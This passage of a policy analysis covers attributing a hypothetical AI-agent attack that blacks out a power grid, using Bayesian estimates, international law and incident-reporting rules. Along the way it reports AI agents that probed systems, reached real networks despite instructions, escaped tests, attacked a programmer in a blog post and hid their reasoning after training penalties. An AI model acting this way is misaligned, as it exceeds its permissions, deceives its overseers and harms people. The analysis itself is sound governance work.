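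Records that neither side controls can supply some of the missing evidence. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe how Transluce, an independent laboratory, used records from the website urlquery.net to find three occasions when agents had probed public data providers for weaknesses. Shared targets, methods and timing tied two of the three to OpenAI's agents.

To trace an attack to a model, investigators can give the suspected model the same task and compare its commands with those in the utility's records. A close match suggests that the model was used, but it does not show who was running it, because a stolen copy behaves just like the original.

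An agent's written reasoning is also weak evidence of its motives. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which models learned to hide bad behaviour after being penalised in training for reasoning about it openly. In an Anthropic experiment that Lemieux and Abouzeid describe, a Claude model was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Investigators should treat such reasoning as possibly self-serving and check it against records of what the agent did.

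### Putting numbers on the explanations

Investigators update the probabilities of the three explanations by multiplying each one by how likely a new piece of evidence would be if that explanation were true, then rescaling the results to add up to 100 percent. The numbers here are invented. Because of the border dispute, the victim state starts out 45 percent sure that the rival state directed the attack, and gives 30 percent to agents acting without instructions and 25 percent to an outsider.

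The developer then hands over records that match the utility's, including the times, commands and server names. They show that the agents were part of a test on the developer's computers, and they contain no sign of an outside login. Suppose investigators would find this evidence 90 percent of the time if the agents had acted without instruction, 60 percent of the time if the state had directed them and 5 percent of the time if an outsider was to blame. Multiplying the prior probabilities by these rates gives 27, 27 and 1.25, which rescale to 49, 49 and 2 percent.

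Next, investigators examine the original transcripts on the developer's machines and find no order to attack the utility. The chance of finding no order is 80 percent if the agents acted without instruction but only 20 percent under either of the other explanations, because an order usually leaves traces. The table then shows two ways the inquiry could continue. In one, investigators rerun the test in a sealed copy of the environment, and the agents attack a simulated utility unprompted. The chance of this is 70 percent if the agents acted without instruction and 20 percent otherwise. In the other, the victim's intelligence service produces an intercepted message in which a rival officer mentions the blackout the day before it happens. The chance of such a message turning up is 50 percent if the state directed the attack and 5 percent otherwise.

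| Stage | Uninstructed agents | State direction | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic leads to the developer's servers | 30% | 45% | 25% |
| The two sets of records match | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| Original transcripts contain no order | 79% | 20% | 1% |
| Then, either: the agents attack again in a rerun | 93% | 7% | Under 1% |
| Or: an officer mentioned the blackout beforehand | 28% | 71% | Under 1% |

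Once the records match, the victim state can be about 98 percent sure that the blackout was caused by agents run from the developer's own systems and not controlled by an outsider. It still sees an even chance that somebody ordered it. Later evidence can lower the probability that a state directed the agents to 7 percent or raise it to 71 percent, but it barely changes the finding on who caused the blackout.

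A leader who hears "98 percent" in a briefing could easily take it as the probability that the rival state attacked. In the earlier model of retaliation, a government would strike only if it were 75 percent sure that the rival state directed the attack. That government should hold back at every stage in the table, but if it confused the two findings, it would strike as soon as the records matched.

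The transcripts are strong evidence because investigators saw the originals. If the rival government had sent copies instead, a guilty government would have sent clean ones too. Suppose clean copies would arrive 80 percent of the time if the agents had acted alone and 60 percent of the time if the government had directed them. The chance of state direction would then fall from 49 percent to only 42 percent, rather than to 20 percent.

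The rival might also refuse access, but an innocent government with unrelated secrets might do the same. If innocent governments refuse half the time and guilty ones 80 percent of the time, a refusal raises the chance of state direction from 49 to about 60 percent, which is suspicious but far from proof.

The arithmetic also assumes that each piece of evidence is independent of the others. If the same person forged both the logs and the transcripts, the two should count as one piece of evidence, and 79 percent would be much too high.

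### Knowing who acted without knowing why

Real incidents show the same gap. Lemieux and Abouzeid grouped 18 incidents from 2026 into 16 entries and rated confidence in the actor and in the cause separately. They had high confidence about the actor in 13 entries but about the cause in only one, an academic experiment in which AI pricing agents kept prices high without any agreement.

In four incidents, Anthropic's models got into real systems during hacking exercises, although their instructions said they had no internet access. In July, Anthropic mainly blamed the software and procedures around the models, partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September, it concluded that the models had been biased towards reading the evidence as signs of a simulation, but it did not change its account of what they had done.

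These ratings probably overstate how well investigators of a future attack would do. Lemieux and Abouzeid left out cases where people directed the AI, and most of their evidence came from developers who chose to disclose it. The entry with the lowest confidence about the actor involved an agent that published a blog post attacking a programmer who had rejected its code. The agent's operator was at first anonymous. A foreign intelligence service running a copied model would be at least as hard to identify.

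Even a developer with full access to its own system may not know why it misbehaved. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI could only suggest that several changes that had each looked harmless might have caused the problem together.

Controlled reruns are the best way to test an explanation. When Anthropic added signs that an attack was unauthorised, one of its models attacked much less often. In the blackout case, investigators could remove the suspected cause, such as an impossible task or a misleading instruction, and see whether the attacks stopped. They would need access to the same version of the model, which the owner may consider its most valuable secret.

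### When a state answers for AI agents

The usual starting point for state responsibility is a set of articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. The articles were written with human beings in mind, and no international court is known to have applied them to an AI agent.

A state is legally responsible for the acts of its own agencies. If the rival's army or intelligence service ran the agents, the blackout would almost certainly count as the state's act. It probably would even if the agents went further than their operators wanted. Even then, lawyers disagree about whether an unintended attack can be an illegal use of force.

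Under Article 8, a state is responsible for a private developer's conduct if the developer acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice set a demanding test for this in 1986, when it ruled on American support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. The United States had armed, paid and trained the rebels, but the court held that it would be responsible for their abuses only if it had effective control of the operations in which they took place. By this test, a defence contract with the developer or a government shareholding in it would not be enough to make the state responsible.

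AI agents make it harder to say what counts as an instruction. Suppose officials ask the developer for agents that could disable the victim's power grid in a war, and the agents disable it early, during an exercise, though the officials never ordered an attack. According to the Commission's commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions is not generally responsible if private people carry them out unlawfully. But it is responsible for acts under its effective control, even if those who committed them ignored its particular instructions.

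Effective control over AI agents that choose their own steps could mean choosing the target or only being able to switch the agents off. Lawyers may later settle on either meaning, so investigators should establish who could have stopped the agents, when those people learned of the attack, and what they did next.

A state can also be responsible for failing to prevent harm. In 1946, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid them, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships. The court also allowed a victim without access to the other state's territory to rely more heavily on circumstantial evidence. This ruling, in the Corfu Channel case, is the closest precedent for a blackout whose cause remains undetermined.

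By that reasoning, the rival state would be responsible if it knew that agents had escaped and did not take reasonable steps to stop them or warn anyone. But Britain and Israel have questioned whether a binding duty of this kind applies to cyber operations. A government might also prefer not to know about escapes, because if its laws make developers report them, it can no longer plead ignorance when an escaped agent attacks a neighbour.

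The rival government could also become responsible afterwards. In 1980 the same court held that Iran had made the occupation of the American embassy in Tehran its own act by endorsing it. A government that told the developer to leave its agents inside the utility's network would run the same risk.

These distinctions limit the lawful response. If the rival failed to prevent harm, the victim could demand compensation or take proportionate countermeasures, such as suspending an obligation it owes the rival. On the usual view, that failure alone would not justify using force in self-defence.

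### What developers already have to report

Laws in the European Union, California and New York require developers to report some AI incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares what triggers a report under these laws. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act sets a reporting deadline of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days for other serious incidents.

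In the invented blackout, the utility restored power after nine hours, so the developer could argue that the disruption was not irreversible and that Article 73's two-day deadline did not apply. The article might not apply at all, because it concerns high-risk systems already on the European market, and the agents escaped from a test of an unreleased model.

California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and nobody died in the blackout. Large-scale harm can also count, but *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) puts the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion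 in property damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses California's definition of an incident.

SB 53 covers one kind of incident before any harm occurs, in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring and the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. But it excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it.

The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, also counts only if it leads to death or injury. This is a serious gap for attribution. A developer that reported a theft in March would have good evidence for the outsider explanation after a blackout in December, but if it first mentioned the theft the morning after, it would sound as if it were making excuses.

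Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response. Help with weapons of mass destruction, the theft of a model's weights and a developer's loss of control would each trigger a response immediately, even before anyone had confirmed harm. When they applied the criteria to ten incidents, five warranted international coordination, which they call escalation, two warranted an alert and three warranted no international response.

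The framework leaves out military AI targeting because it follows existing laws that exclude military uses. This exclusion would cause trouble after the blackout, because nobody would know at first whether the agents had escaped from a company's test or an army had deployed them. An escape would trigger an immediate response, but an attack by an army might fall outside the framework. Criteria for international alerts would work better if they depended on the damage rather than the suspected cause.

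### Who could investigate today

AI security institutes have some of the skills an inquiry needs. Britain's institute runs agents in controlled conditions and records what they do, much as a rerun of the blackout would require. But it is part of a government, and a state in a dispute with Britain or its allies would have reason to distrust it. Its tests in July also affected people outside the test environment, so an institute could itself be a suspect.

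Few such bodies could compel a developer to cooperate. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the European Union and nineteen countries that host no leading AI developer. Almost none of the evaluation bodies it identified had the power to act on their findings, and only 22 percent of the provisions it examined were in binding law. If the blackout hit one of these countries, its investigators would have little authority over the foreign company they were examining.

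Private evaluators such as METR can build experience across incidents. Lemieux and Abouzeid list a METR review of Anthropic's four incidents as under way. But these evaluators work by invitation, and the developer usually sets the terms, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face. An American non-profit would probably not convince Beijing that an American developer's agents had acted alone. The proposed international bodies for attributing cyberattacks could have helped, but no government has created one.

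Schwab and colleagues cite a Chatham House argument that global coordination on AI will become feasible only after a cross-border crisis, and only through existing institutions. If that is right, the first inquiry will have to borrow its staff and rules from them. The rival and victim states could appoint a small joint panel in the style of the 1907 Hague Convention, and institutes and private evaluators from several countries could supply the technical staff. Neither China nor the United States has publicly adopted anything like this proposal.

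### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Their officials held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House announced the "bilateral communication channel" on 25 September, after President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China's foreign ministry described the agreement in similar terms. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House had not said when the channel would start, which incidents would qualify or what information the two governments would share.

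As late as 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that the two countries were establishing the channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said they both saw minimal safeguards as a good thing but had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz, *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*).

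Bessent also said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. By late November there was no public sign that the incident channel was in use. Trump and Xi are expected to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

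Experts have begun to suggest what the channel should cover. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as from an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The blackout would meet both tests, but the Medicare intrusion would meet only Triolo's.

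Triolo adds that both governments would first have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents. Washington can't warn Beijing about an escape it hasn't heard of, and California's law covers only some incidents and sends the reports to a state office.

A warning also has to be believable, because even a guilty government would say that its developer's agents had acted alone. The statement becomes useful when it includes details the victim can check, such as the agents' server addresses, the times of their commands and the passwords they took. A warning that arrives before the victim has noticed the attack is more convincing, because a guilty government would rarely give up the surprise. A victim that disbelieves the explanation can still use the addresses to block the agents.

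### A proposed sequence for an inquiry

The two findings should be published separately, because investigators can usually establish who acted long before they know why. The timetable below is a proposal, and its last column shows how little of it already exists.

| When | Proposed step | What existed in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any incident | Agree on possible panel members, contact points and the records developers must keep | A planned US–China channel, with no published rules |
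| First 24 hours | Stop the agents, preserve the records and warn the victim | Reporting laws that cover some incidents |
| By day 3 | Exchange checkable details and deposit fingerprints of the records with a neutral body | No known arrangement between rival states |
| By day 10 | Interim finding on who acted | Companies comparing records voluntarily |
| By day 30 | Second interim finding, on logins, instructions and any sign of state direction | Outside evaluators whom developers invite |
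| By day 90 | Final finding on the cause | No international body with this task |

The first day matters most for preserving evidence. The developer has to stop the agents without deleting their records. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep information about the incident and give it to investigators on request. For the blackout, this would include the exact version of the model, its instructions and written reasoning, the surrounding software, and the permissions on every tool.

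The developer should then calculate a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. If a neutral body holds the fingerprints by day 3, investigators can detect any later change to the files. The fingerprints would not expose records forged before the deposit, so investigators would still have to compare the files with records from the utility and outside services.

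Investigators would carry out sealed reruns later. They could work in a secure room on the developer's premises and leave without a copy of the model. They would choose the tests themselves, because the developer could otherwise avoid the conditions that made the agents attack. A representative of the rival state could watch for leaks of unrelated secrets but should have no power to stop a test.

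An interim finding on day 10 would come too late for the fastest retaliation. The United States struck Syria three days after the gas attack on Khan Shaykhun, and a counterattack on the rival's computer networks could begin within hours. Such a finding would have been in time for two slower decisions. India struck Pakistan fifteen days after the Pahalgam attack, and South Korea imposed sanctions almost two months after the Cheonan sank. Ten days is also optimistic. OpenAI connected its agents with the attack on Hugging Face about a week after Hugging Face had shut them out, but it took twelve weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion.

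In the first three days, the inquiry can affect escalation only through the warning, the preserved records and the promise of access. Meanwhile, the victim can protect itself by blocking the developer's servers and running the utility by hand. That removes one reason to strike immediately, the fear that the agents will come back.

Access could also be part of a bargain. The victim would agree not to use force until the day 10 finding, provided that the agents stayed switched off and the rival preserved the evidence and admitted investigators by day 3. The victim would keep its right to respond to a new attack. Pakistan's 2025 offer of a neutral inquiry contained no such terms.

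The interim finding could lead to headlines that the rival developer's agents had left two million people without power. Those headlines would be accurate, but they would probably increase the pressure to retaliate. The panel should therefore put what it knows about the actor and what it doesn't know about the cause in the same sentence, with a probability for each explanation. It could also let both governments read the report a day before publication, so that the rival could apologise or offer compensation as the news came out.

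If the panel has not established the cause by day 90, it should publish its final probabilities and list the tests and records that would change them. It should also report whether the rival government knew that the agents had escaped, because that knowledge could make the state responsible even if nobody ever establishes why the agents attacked.
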